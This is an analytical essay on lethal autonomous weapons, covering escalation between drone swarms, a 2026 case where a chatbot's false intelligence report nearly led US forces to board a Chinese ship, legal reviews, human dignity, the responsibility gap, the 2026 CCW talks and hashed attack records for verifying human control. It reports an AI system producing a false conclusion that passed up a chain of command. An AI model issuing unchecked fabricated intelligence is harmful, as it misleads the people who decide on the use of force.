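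A clash between conventional swarms could therefore make a nuclear war more likely even if machines have no part in decisions about nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer add a more direct danger, that swarms might attack the antennas and sensors of nuclear forces or threaten submarines that carry nuclear missiles. An attacker may have little hope of disarming the enemy this way, but even the possibility would make both sides more nervous. Addressing Bläsius's worry thus means protecting the time people have for checking, as well as their formal right to decide.

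### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error nearly caused a confrontation, although no autonomous weapon was involved. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The intelligence report had circulated across the American armed forces and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

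The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes how the mistake happened. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot drew on secret and public material and produced the false conclusion about nuclear components. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to put the text into the usual format, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders took it for an ordinary report. Aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how it had been produced, and stopped the operation.

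CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). US Central Command did not immediately comment. The claim about war is a judgement about what might have followed. Boarding the ship would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but a war would have required further decisions in Washington and Beijing.

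Having humans in the loop did not stop the mistake at first. People at every level passed it on, and the familiar format probably made that easier. The mistake was caught because a cargo ship is slow and a boarding takes preparation, which left somebody time to reread the report. In a clash between two swarms, nobody would have had that time. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the American forces had no common rules for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. It may therefore have been luck that somebody reread the report.

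### Keeping the machines slow or apart

Some experts do not expect autonomous weapons to make escalation more likely, because they put fewer soldiers at risk, according to The Forge, a website of the Australian defence department. This is plausible, because a government that has lost a drone does not have to answer to a grieving family and can more easily decide not to retaliate. But the lower risk also makes it easier to use force in the first place, as Altmann warns, and he and Sauer cite war games that confirm this for unmanned systems in general. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the other side loses people too.

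States could also agree on how their machines behave near each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. The new agreement would give states a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. A commander who knows that the other side's drones often make sudden turns is less likely to authorise software that treats a turn as an attack, although information alone does not slow a swarm down.

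Altmann and Sauer considered a stricter agreement, in which the leading powers would limit or exclude encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and ban nuclear weapons as targets. They thought it unlikely, because any state able to build autonomous weapons would lose too much military strength by agreeing. This is plausible for a rule that also applies in war. But the danger of starting a war by accident arises in peacetime and crises, and a rule limited to those periods would sacrifice much less of that strength, because both sides could drop it once fighting began.

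The simplest limit would be a minimum distance between fleets. At the speed of Altmann's supersonic missile, they would have to stay about 86 kilometres apart to give a commander two minutes. Each side could check the distance by radar, whereas it cannot inspect the other's software. Fleets could easily stay that far apart on the open ocean, but the Strait of Hormuz is less than 40 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. There, the limits would have to be built into the software, and each side would have to trust the other's.

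## Whether law and human dignity require a human decision

If software could reliably ignore false alarms and choose targets well, anyone who values human control only as a means of preventing wrongful deaths could let the machine decide. Others believe that a person must decide on an attack even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Both sides appeal to the law of war and, in Germany, to the constitution.

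### One strike near Kunduz

In *Letale Autonome Waffensysteme (LAWS)* (2018), Hans-Georg Dederer, a law professor in Passau, uses a real attack to examine what the law would require of a machine. On 4 September 2009, the German colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers in the Kunduz region of Afghanistan. The Taliban had hijacked the tankers and got them stuck on a sandbank in a river. Two 500-pound bombs destroyed them and killed an unknown number of people, between just over ten and somewhat more than a hundred. Dederer asks what an armed, fully autonomous aircraft would have had to determine in Klein's place.

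To comply with the principle of distinction, it would have had to tell lawful targets from civilians among the people on the sandbank. Some were Taliban, while others were helping to free the tankers or filling containers with fuel. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Someone towing a tanker for the Taliban comes closer to direct participation than someone carrying fuel home. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian.

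To judge proportionality, the aircraft would have had to weigh the expected harm to civilians, including any at a farmstead 250 metres away, against the military advantage of denying the Taliban tankers and fuel that they could have used for attacks on the Bundeswehr. The rule forbids only harm that is clearly out of proportion to the advantage. Taking precautions would have meant considering whether to use other bombs, fly low to warn people away, or send ground troops instead.

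Klein had several hours, technical reconnaissance and an informant at the scene. The machine would have needed the same information, as well as background knowledge about the conflict and the region, and would have had to revise its assessment as people came and went. German federal prosecutors closed their investigation of Klein in April 2010.

### Which judgments software can make

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, whom TAB cites, divides proportionality into an easy and a hard problem. The easy problem is how to hit a chosen target with the least harm to civilians. American forces already use a program called "Bugsplat" to help select and guide the munition. The hard problem is whether the target justifies the remaining harm.

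Lives and tankers can't be measured in the same unit, and the value of a target changes during a war. TAB gives the example of the enemy's command and communication links. Destroying them may be decisive at the start but highly counterproductive once the two sides are trying to negotiate. A program can still produce an answer if someone gives it an exchange rate, such as no more than five civilian deaths for a fuel tanker. But that person has then made the hard decision in advance, without knowing anything about the situation at the sandbank.

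Uncertainty makes this harder. Suppose 80 people are standing around the tankers and the software gives each of them a 75 per cent chance of being a fighter. If these estimates are independent, about 20 of the people are civilians. But if they all rest on one informant, who says that everyone there is a fighter and is right three times out of four, there is a 25 per cent chance that all 80 are civilians. The expected number of civilians is 20 in both cases, but a careful officer would act differently in each. In the second case, one more source might show whether the informant is right, but a program that reports only the average gives the officer no reason to look for one.

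In 2020, TAB considered software unable to make such judgments for the foreseeable future, partly because it doubted that anyone could turn open-ended legal rules into program code. That part of its reasoning is outdated, because language models learn from examples and can apply vaguely worded rules without a programmer spelling out every case. Researchers have begun to test them on this. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) presents a benchmark that measures how often language models choose civilian or dual-use targets in military decisions.

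Another of TAB's examples is less dated. Software can easily recognise a warship, but an experienced sailor might notice from the position of the hull and the smoke from the engine room that the ship is in distress and can no longer fight. A current model might detect the smoke too, but it is hard to know beforehand whether it would also correctly interpret other unusual signs that nobody thought to test.

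Dederer shares many of these doubts but does not conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful. He separates the law on weapons, which bans some of them, from the law on their use. A weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may still be lawful to use where there are no civilians, but the commander has to keep it away from places like the sandbank. TAB is more sceptical, because circumstances can change between planning and attack. It wants someone to assess distinction, proportionality and precautions together immediately before the weapon strikes.

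### Whether the rules presuppose a human

Some lawyers and philosophers believe that better software could never make autonomous attacks lawful. The philosopher Peter Asaro interprets the openness of the legal rules as an appeal to combatants' humanity. Others argue that proportionality requires a subjective judgement, which only a person can make.

Dederer replies by citing a 2003 judgment of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. He takes this to be an objective standard that a machine could in principle meet. He even sees an opportunity, because programmers would force lawyers to state their criteria more precisely.

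This answers the claim about subjectivity but leaves a practical problem, because the tribunal's test is a way for judges to review an attack and doesn't explain how to decide on one. An enemy can also exploit precise criteria in war. If it learns that the software accepts up to five civilian deaths for a tanker, it can make sure that six civilians are always nearby.

Another argument starts from the legal scholar Marco Sassòli's point that the law addresses human beings, not machines. Dederer considers this point trivial. In his view, it means that people who plan attacks must take precautions, but legally it matters whether the precautions work. He therefore sees human control as a means of giving the rules full effect, necessary only where they cannot take full effect without it.

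Dederer takes an objection by the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti more seriously. They treat warfare as an exercise of state power, comparable to an authority's decision about a citizen. An authority with discretion has to use it in each individual case, whereas a program's response is fixed in advance. Dederer suggests treating the program like the guidelines that German authorities issue to steer their officials' discretion. But officials who follow such guidelines may have to depart from them in an unusual case, and when an autonomous weapon meets such a case, there may be no official to notice it.

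Dederer has the better argument about existing law, because no treaty rule he examines expressly requires a person to decide on each attack. But he would require a machine to justify its assessments in a way people can follow. It would also have to remain in the chain of command, if possible within reach of a human order at all times, which jamming would often prevent.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

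Dederer's approach depends heavily on lawyers examining a weapon before an army introduces it. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the British campaign organisation takes its name, obliges states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty also applies in peacetime, as Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*.

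The treaty does not prescribe a procedure for such reviews, and TAB found that few states carried them out. It cites a 2006 Red Cross list of nine countries that did, including Germany, whose defence ministry keeps the results secret. The United States reviews its weapons although it has not joined the treaty. Israel has not joined either, and according to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* (2026), it does not review its weapons.

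Reviewers consider a weapon's expected use, not every conceivable abuse. This is fairly simple for a bomb, whose blast doesn't change between the review and the attack, but harder for software. To be 95 per cent sure that a program misidentifies fewer than one target in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake, under conditions that resemble the coming war. An update can change any of these results, so strictly speaking the testers have to start again after each one. If a manufacturer updates its drones every week, as Helsing reportedly does in Ukraine, they need about 3,000 new trials a week. They can run the trials in a simulation, but it will cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

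A system that continues to learn in use may also unlearn what its trainers taught it. Dederer therefore wants armies to monitor such weapons constantly, correct them and switch them off if necessary. An army that wants to keep newly learned abilities would have to ask whether they amount to a substantial change, which would require a new review. Lawyers have faced a similar question with cyber weapons, which also change after their first review, and GCSP's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on that experience for guidance on when learning AI needs a new review.

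In her study for GIGA (2026), Sara Bazoobandi concludes that such learning makes a review before deployment meaningless, except when software learns only from fixed data before its use. Her conclusion is right for a weapon that changes its own behaviour during a mission. But armies can avoid this problem by freezing the software before launch and reviewing each new version, as long as the reviews keep pace with the updates. Frequent updates are therefore the harder problem in practice, because armies have an obvious reason to want them and Article 36 does not define when an altered weapon counts as new.

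### Whether armies are already breaking the law

Bazoobandi also argues that autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan already violate the protocol's articles on distinction and indiscriminate attacks, because they cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban surroundings.

Her evidence does not support this conclusion. She describes no individual attack and gives no error rates. Her table of existing systems includes two loitering munitions used in Ukraine, the American Switchblade and the Iranian Shahed-136, but she classes both as having a human in the loop, so they fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon that she adopts. She gives only "multiple locations" for the two weapons she classes as "out of the loop", the Harpy and an American cluster bomb that seeks the heat of vehicles. The table lists no system for Gaza or Sudan. In a separate table on the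 principles of the law, she derives the duties to review weapons and provide legal advisers from Article 86 of the protocol. Those duties are in Articles 36 and 82, while Article 86 concerns the failure to act, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) correctly notes.

The legal argument is also missing a step. The existence of a weapon that cannot tell people apart in a city does not break the law, but using it there may well do so. The ICRC (2026) points out that the law already prohibits weapons that nobody can reliably direct at a specific military objective, and considers this particularly relevant to opaque systems. A prosecutor would still have to show that this applied to a particular weapon in a particular attack. The study is therefore a reasonable warning about such weapons in cities, but not proof of existing violations. Human control would not have prevented all violations, since the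 Russian pilots who attack civilians along the Dnipro can see whom they are hitting.

### A person as a data point

According to the argument from human dignity, killing by machine wrongs the victims, whatever the machine's error rate and even if the law permits their deaths, because it treats them as objects that match a pattern. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Eberechukwu Owuamanam (2026) calls an autonomous weapon a machine without conscience that selects its targets by processing sensor data.

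In Germany this argument has a basis in the constitution. Under Article 1 of the Basic Law, human dignity is inviolable, and lawyers often explain this with Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that shooting down the plane would treat the innocent passengers as things and strip them of their rights, even if they would probably have died anyway and no matter how many others the state could have saved.

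War is different, since soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers. But according to TAB, human dignity requires even in war that those who take a life at least recognise the victim as a human being. A machine can classify a shape as human, but it has no empathy and cannot understand what it means to be human. The international lawyer Robin Geiß adds that leaving the decision to a machine rules out mercy.

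The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves object that the crews of long-range weapons such as artillery do not recognise the individuality of people 30 kilometres away either, and that mines cannot do so at all. If that violates dignity, then so does most modern warfare. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher looks instead at what victims experience. Constant fear of an unpredictable attack can be degrading, but hidden mines and remotely piloted drones also cause this fear.

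Dederer adds the legal objection that the law of war allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants because of their status, in order to weaken the other side, without making a moral judgement about each of them. He argues that because the Basic Law expressly permits armed forces for defence, its guarantee of human dignity cannot forbid what the law of war allows.

Defenders of the argument can reply that someone at least decides to fire a shell at a given place and time, and can decide not to. This distinguishes artillery from a machine that searches for targets for hours, but hardly from a missile aimed at a barracks full of people whom nobody has considered individually. Mines are more like autonomous weapons, but the comparison does little to support the case for such weapons, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because they maim civilians.

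The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that select people by their features, weak against those that target radars, and does not apply to those that shoot down unmanned drones. This fits the ICRC's (2026) proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target humans directly. But the argument also applies more widely than its supporters usually claim. If reducing people to data is wrong, then using software to score them as suspected militants is also wrong, even when an officer approves the strike.

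TAB acknowledges that the argument rests on contested assumptions, but concludes that the mere possibility of a violation should be enough for the German government to do without autonomous weapons and work for an international ban. This conclusion needs a better account of what makes autonomous weapons worse, because Jenkins and Purves have raised the same possibility for artillery, which TAB does not propose to abolish.

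### Who answers for an attack nobody foresaw

Suppose an army has reviewed a weapon properly, maintained it well and used it according to its instructions, but the weapon still attacks a group of civilians because its software reacted in a way nobody could have predicted. The commander neither intended nor foresaw the attack. The programmers had no control over the mission, and the manufacturer met every standard. As Dederer says, it would be absurd to punish the machine, for instance by scrapping it. Prosecutors could have charged a soldier who attacked the civilians. In this case, a court could convict only a person who foresaw the attack, or should have foreseen it, and could have prevented it, and there is no such person. The philosopher Robert Sparrow described this responsibility gap in 2007.

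*Warfare* (2026) replies that even if a machine has no guilty mind, a person decided to use it. Military law already holds commanders responsible for more than their own actions. Under the German code of crimes against international law, they can be liable if they knowingly order a crime or neglect their duty to supervise, even through carelessness.

However, the rules on command responsibility are meant for cases in which a subordinate commits a crime, and a machine does not commit one because it has no guilty mind. Courts cannot extend the rules to machines, because criminal law forbids analogies at the defendant's expense. Legislators would have to close this part of the gap.

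The gap is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only first-time errors and errors that are foreseeable only in large numbers. Commanders who send a weapon into a town for which nobody approved it are still responsible, as are programmers who ignore a known fault. Once a type of error has occurred and the army knows about it, the next commander can foresee it too. If a weapon misidentifies one target in 1,000 and an army uses it 5,000 times, its leaders can expect about five wrongful attacks, although no individual commander can foresee causing one of them. Whoever accepted the error rate and ordered the weapon in such numbers should be responsible for these five.

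States could also take responsibility themselves. TAB argues that switching on the weapon is an act for which the state must answer, even if it cannot predict the result. Dederer disagrees, arguing that under current law a state is liable only for conduct that breaches an obligation, and that someone who uses a properly reviewed weapon as instructed has breached none.

Both see a solution in strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Dog owners can be liable for a bite they could not have prevented, and under a 1972 convention, states must pay for any damage their space objects cause on the ground. Dederer would allow a state to escape liability by proving that it had taken due care. This would reopen the gap in the case that created it, where harm occurs despite due care, though victims would at least not have to prove negligence. Suing the manufacturer is hardly an alternative, because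 victims would have to trace the harm to a defect in secret military software.

Courts could also blame the wrong person. *Humanity in War* warns that pressing a button may be enough for guilt under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, even if the operator had no time to check what the machine proposed. It therefore argues that criminal responsibility should require effective control. There is good reason to protect operators in this way, but doing so widens the responsibility gap unless someone higher up is held responsible for giving them so little time.

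Compensation does not settle the moral question either. Sparrow fears that killing would become like a natural disaster, for which nobody has to answer to their own conscience. But people can be to blame for starting something they cannot control. Bernhard Koch and Rinke, who wrote an expert report for TAB, ask whether anyone can justify starting such a process. A commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable has a reason not to launch it near civilians and is to blame for ignoring that reason, even if no court can convict them.

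### Arkin's more lawful machine

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has worked on military robots for the US defence department and others, believes that machines could one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. If so, he argues, armies would have a moral duty to use them. He starts from the pessimistic assumption that wars will continue and that people will go on committing atrocities in them.

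According to TAB, Arkin argues that a robot can wait before it shoots because it does not have to protect its own life. It feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it can have better sensors and combine more information. He also says people tend to ignore facts that do not fit what they expect, which may explain why an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

He has designed an "ethical governor" for such robots, a module that sits between the part that plans an action and the part that carries it out. It checks each planned use of force against the law and the army's rules of engagement and blocks any that would violate them. A human operator could overrule the module but would have to take responsibility for doing so.

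TAB answers that the promised benefits lie in the future and that Arkin underestimates how much interpretation the law requires. Some researchers have proposed that the governor call in a person whenever a case is morally difficult. But the governor would then have to recognise such cases reliably, which is hard for a system whose moral judgement is in doubt.

TAB also asks what "better than a human" means. In thick fog, a machine might identify only a few targets correctly and still outperform a soldier, but that would not make the attack acceptable. It might be fairer to compare the machine with a soldier who has the same sensors and software, and this combination could often beat the machine alone. The kind of error matters as well. TAB describes a program that recognised only one of two pictures that differed in a single pixel, a mistake no person would make.

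The number of attacks matters too. Software that halves civilian deaths per attack still increases total deaths by half if the army attacks three times as often. The organisation Article 36 sees a pattern of more attacks and little human evaluation in recent wars, and does not want imagined benefits to outweigh it.

Arkin's governor would be more convincing as a check on soldiers than as a replacement for them. Suppose soldiers alone would approve 100 of 1,000 unlawful targets, and the software alone would approve 50. If both must agree and their mistakes are independent, they would approve only five. Requiring agreement would also block some lawful attacks, and the benefit shrinks if soldiers defer to the software. Still, when there is time for both to decide, anyone who wants fewer wrongful deaths has reason to prefer this arrangement to a machine that decides alone.

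The dispute over principle remains for cases in which the machine alone is safer. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians in 1,000 attacks and a machine kills five. Those who consider a human decision a duty in itself must accept five more deaths. They could cite the Constitutional Court, which refused to weigh lives against each other, but that case concerned a state deliberately killing innocent people, whereas here the civilians die by mistake either way. The five additional victims have dignity too, so a strict duty is hard to defend when the target is a radar. It is easier to defend when the machine selects people, because the objection then also concerns the people it targets.

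Arkin has proposed a moratorium on building and using such machines while research continues, and he rejects a ban mainly because it would end that research. Geiß doubts that matching a good soldier would be enough. A soldier may kill to survive, but a robot has no life to lose and could almost always hold back, so he considers a rule that autonomous weapons may use only non-lethal force. Dederer finds no basis for a stricter standard in current law. In his view, the law holds machines to the same standard as soldiers, so states would first have to agree on a stricter one.

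## Whether international rules can secure human control

States have been looking for such a standard in Geneva since 2014. Alwardt and Polle (2018), in *Internationale Rüstungskontrollbemühungen zu autonomen Waffensystemen*, write that the parties to the CCW at first seemed to agree on rejecting weapons that use force against people without human intervention. At later meetings, not all of them would still affirm this. An informal group of experts met three times up to 2016, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017.

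In 2019 the experts adopted guiding principles under which the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because, as Bruun and colleagues quote, "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles establish who is accountable for an attack, but they don't require anyone to look at the target beforehand.

Since then, more and more states have supported a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully under the law of war, and the second would limit all others. In this version the first tier adds little, because using such weapons is already unlawful. The 2022 proposal by Germany, France and five other states would have gone further by banning weapons that operate outside human control. In either version, the practical effect depends mostly on the limits in the second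 tier.

In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked its group of governmental experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This mandate allowed diplomats to write rules for three years without deciding whether the rules would be legally binding.

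Austria and other states have taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a decision. In May 2025, 96 states took part in the first consultations there. They also discussed police use of autonomous weapons and the danger that armed groups might obtain them, topics that hardly fit into talks about the law of war. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold 2026) reports that 163 states voted for a resolution on 29 October 2026. Such resolutions show what most governments want, but they are not binding.

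### What states agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, the expert group in Geneva adopted its final report by consensus. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target and cause loss of life without an operator's intervention.

Most states had opposed the words "identify" and "lethal", which the United States, Russia, China and Israel had insisted on keeping. Critics feared that "lethal" would exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. The loophole is probably small, because the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and almost any explosive drone can kill.

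The definition may even be broader than its drafters intended. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In a modern network, one sensor may find the target, another confirm it and a third guide the weapon. The next attack may use a different combination. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can contribute to such an attack, and states might then have to review its legality.

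Software such as Lavender or Maven still falls outside the definition of autonomous weapons as long as a person has to approve each target. Thomas Küchenmeister, spokesman for Stop Killer Robots in Germany, complained in November that hardly any human control is left when soldiers have only seconds to check an AI proposal. He is right, but a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not require militaries to give those soldiers more time.

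The June 2026 draft still called for "human judgment and control". Pakistan had explained a year earlier that judgment means deciding whether an attack is lawful, and control means being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping the attack.

The experts settled on "control and human judgment" instead. Portugal and Pakistan objected to this word order because "control" might then include control by the machine. An army using the loitering munition over a town could argue that its staff exercised human judgment before the launch and that the munition's software controlled the attack afterwards. That argument is close to the American position, which emphasises the commander's intention, but far from Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks.

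### The safeguards that disappeared

The experts also removed several provisions that had been in the June draft. They are listed in 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly:

- States had to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain a weapon's operation to a sufficient degree.
- They were not to use a weapon if they could not foresee and limit the effects of the attack as the law requires.
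- They were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully.
- A weapon was not to change its targets or mission substantially without a person's approval.
- States had to review a weapon again after changes that affected how it identified, selected or engaged targets.
- They had to limit the number of attacks a weapon could carry out on its own.

Russia, India and Israel argued that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day, describing traceability as the ability to record, preserve and reconstruct a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. The provision still failed, so vagueness was probably not the only objection.

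States also disagreed about the provision on foreseeable effects. The United States considered it superfluous because another provision already required states to use these weapons in accordance with international law. Israel argued that the law requires only a reasonable effort to estimate the harm from the information available before an attack, not that users can foresee the effects of the weapon itself. The provision would therefore have added a real obligation if Israel was right, but none if the United States was. Austria pointed out that the provision had been in the draft for a long time without anyone objecting.

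Its removal matters for the loitering munition because no other limit in the December 2025 draft distinguished an attack over open country from one over a town. Lawyers now have to rely on the general rules of the law of war, which predate the talks. The provision on renewed reviews would also have clarified when an updated weapon needs a new review, which existing law does not specify.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. This assessment is reasonable, since negotiators can put provisions back in. But the states that objected in September can object again, and under the consensus rule any one of them can block agreement.

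### The review conference of November 2026

From 16 to 21 November, the 128 parties met in Geneva to decide what should follow. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. A year later there were more than 70, including France and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states in favour of binding rules at 98.

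Two timetables were under discussion. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a finished draft in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

At the start of the conference, Russia refused to adopt the agenda, demanding that the European Union and other observers lose most of their right to speak. Because the conference decides by consensus, this amounted to a veto, and delegates had to continue in informal meetings closed to the public. Like Russia, the United States opposed a treaty and rejected a mandate to negotiate one, and Israel, Belarus and the United Kingdom also had reservations, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026). The Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer remarked that some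 people were hiding behind Russia. Germany had favoured a binding treaty but signalled during the week that it would accept less.

In the early hours of 21 November, the parties instructed the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026) recounts that the Swiss diplomat Reto Wollenmann had shown colleagues a sentence proposing a similar compromise on his phone at a reception on the conference's first evening. He suggested preparing the way for negotiations and letting states decide later whether the result would be legally or politically binding.

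The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The step is small but real compared with the 2023 mandate, because the experts may now write the instrument itself and not just its elements. Whether it will bind anyone has been an open question since the talks began. Even if everything goes well, a manufacturer that updates its drones' software weekly will have done so about 100 times before the experts finish.

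### The same drone under two kinds of software

A binding treaty would still need a way to detect violations. A software update can turn a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous weapon. Inspectors cannot see this change, and Alwardt and Polle point out that only a close examination of the source code would prove it. People can also arm a civilian drone and convert it the same way.

Inspecting the code would be difficult even if a state agreed to it. Inspectors would have to make sure that the program they examined was the one running on the drones, and the state could install a new version the day after they left. The state would also reveal to foreigners how its weapons recognise targets, and an enemy could use that knowledge to deceive the weapons.

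The September definition makes this harder. If "capable" refers to the software now installed, a software change can turn a drone into an autonomous weapon or back again within minutes. If it includes what the drone could do after an update, the definition covers almost every modern military drone with a camera and a processor. It is difficult to verify whether a drone meets the first reading, and the second is too broad to show much about how an army fights.

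### Altmann's attack records

Altmann avoids the problem by examining attacks instead of weapons. In his 2019 statement to the Bundestag, he referred to a concept he had published with the physicist Mark Gubrud in 2013. Under it, armies would securely record the data from remote control so that they could show afterwards that a person had made the decision.

Such a system could work in four steps:

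1. The control station records what the operator saw, which commands they gave and when.
2. A program calculates a hash from this file, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. The army sends the hash to an international body at once and keeps the file secret.
3. If another state later claims that a machine chose the target, the international body asks for the file.
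4. Inspectors calculate the hash again. If it matches, nobody has changed the file since the attack, and they can check whether a person selected the target.

In cases like the one in Libya, the wreckage of a Kargu-2 cannot show who picked the target. A record of the operator's choice could, even if jamming cut the link seconds later. The army would not have to reveal anything during the fighting, and afterwards it would have to reveal only the files on disputed attacks.

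An army could, however, record its remote-controlled attacks and leave out the autonomous ones. Suppose it carries out 10,000 attacks, 100 of them autonomous. If inspectors choose files from the army's own list, they will find no autonomous attacks, however many files they open. They have to start from attacks that others have documented, for instance with videos, satellite images or witnesses. If outsiders document 500 of the 10,000 at random and the army must produce a file for each, the chance that at least one of the 500 was autonomous is over 99 per cent. With only 69 documented attacks, the chance would be 50 per cent, the level at which a penalty began to deter a state in the earlier example of two rivals.

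These figures hold only if every missing file indicates a violation. In a war, files are also lost when control stations burn or hard drives break. If 5 per cent of the files on attacks in which a human chose the target are lost this way, about 25 of the 500 documented attacks will have no file for that reason, and only about five because a machine chose the target. An accused government could plausibly say that it had lost those five files too, or that the enemy had carried out the attacks. The records would therefore reveal frequent violations much more reliably than occasional ones.

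A government could also fake the approval. The hash shows that nobody altered the file afterwards, but not that a person pressed the button. Software could send the command and produce a convincing record during the attack. Cameras in the control station or sealed equipment would make this harder, though armies would have to let an international body approve the equipment. Sending each hash immediately would let outsiders see how many attacks an army is carrying out and when, but sending them once a day would give the army hours to invent files.

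A genuine record may still document a poor decision. An officer who approved a name from Lavender after 20 seconds would appear in the file as the person who decided, and so would whoever approved the school in Minab as a target. But the same file could also show how long the officer looked and whether a recent picture was available. If a treaty set requirements for both, the records could show how good the control was as well as whether a person was present. Altmann's idea may be more useful here than for the ban he had in mind, because reviewers at a headquarters usually have working computers and a stable connection.

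The records only provide evidence about past attacks, so they cannot prevent a state from preparing autonomous weapons in peacetime and activating them on the first day of a war. That evidence may be enough to make an army follow the rules if it is fighting a long conflict or fears losing its allies' support, but it probably won't restrain a government that expects to win within a week. The traceability provision would have been a natural basis for such records, but it was removed in September, so their supporters must first get it back into the text.

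### A treaty without the great powers

If the experts fail again in 2028, the states that want binding rules could negotiate among themselves, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bruun and colleagues mention this option and a treaty negotiated through the General Assembly.

If states negotiated a treaty outside the CCW, no single state could veto the agenda or weaken every provision. The treaty could explicitly require human control, cover police forces, and set rules for software that proposes targets. It would immediately bind its members' armies and arms companies, and it might also influence states that stayed out. The United States never joined the mine ban but hardly used anti-personnel mines in the following decades. It did supply some to Ukraine in 2024. Other factors, including the kinds of war it fought, may have contributed to its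 restraint.

The same precedent also supports the opposite view. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine ban, and Lithuania also left the ban on cluster munitions. They had accepted these limits when they felt safe, but abandoned them when faced with Russia, a large neighbour that had never accepted them. Autonomous weapons could be even more tempting than mines, especially for a small army short of soldiers. A ban on them would also be harder to verify. A state can destroy its mines in front of witnesses, but it can reinstall deleted software within hours.

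A separate treaty might also damage the talks in Geneva. Wollenmann regards the CCW as one of the last forums on the law of war in which the United States, China and Russia still work together, though their cooperation is less valuable if it mainly serves to postpone a decision. The larger difficulty is that many supporters of binding rules may not want to leave the CCW. In 2025 most states still considered it the best place for now, and the 42 that were ready to negotiate offered to do so within it. Nobody knows how many of the 98 would sign a treaty that their most powerful ally rejected.

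Such a treaty would do little to reassure Poland about Russia, so it would not solve the collective-action problem behind the case for binding rules. It could still work for prohibitions that require its members to give up little. The best candidate is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it most resembles the mine ban and Sauer considers such weapons out of the question for the Bundeswehr anyway. States would lose less by starting the treaty process after 2028 than now, since opponents could blame them for the new mandate's failure if they left the talks while it was running. But they would have to say soon that they are prepared to leave, because otherwise the United States and Russia have no reason to fear another delay.

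### Whether a company can set the limits

Until there is a treaty, the companies that supply the software can impose their own conditions. Anthropic tried this with the US armed forces, allowing them to use its model Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person.

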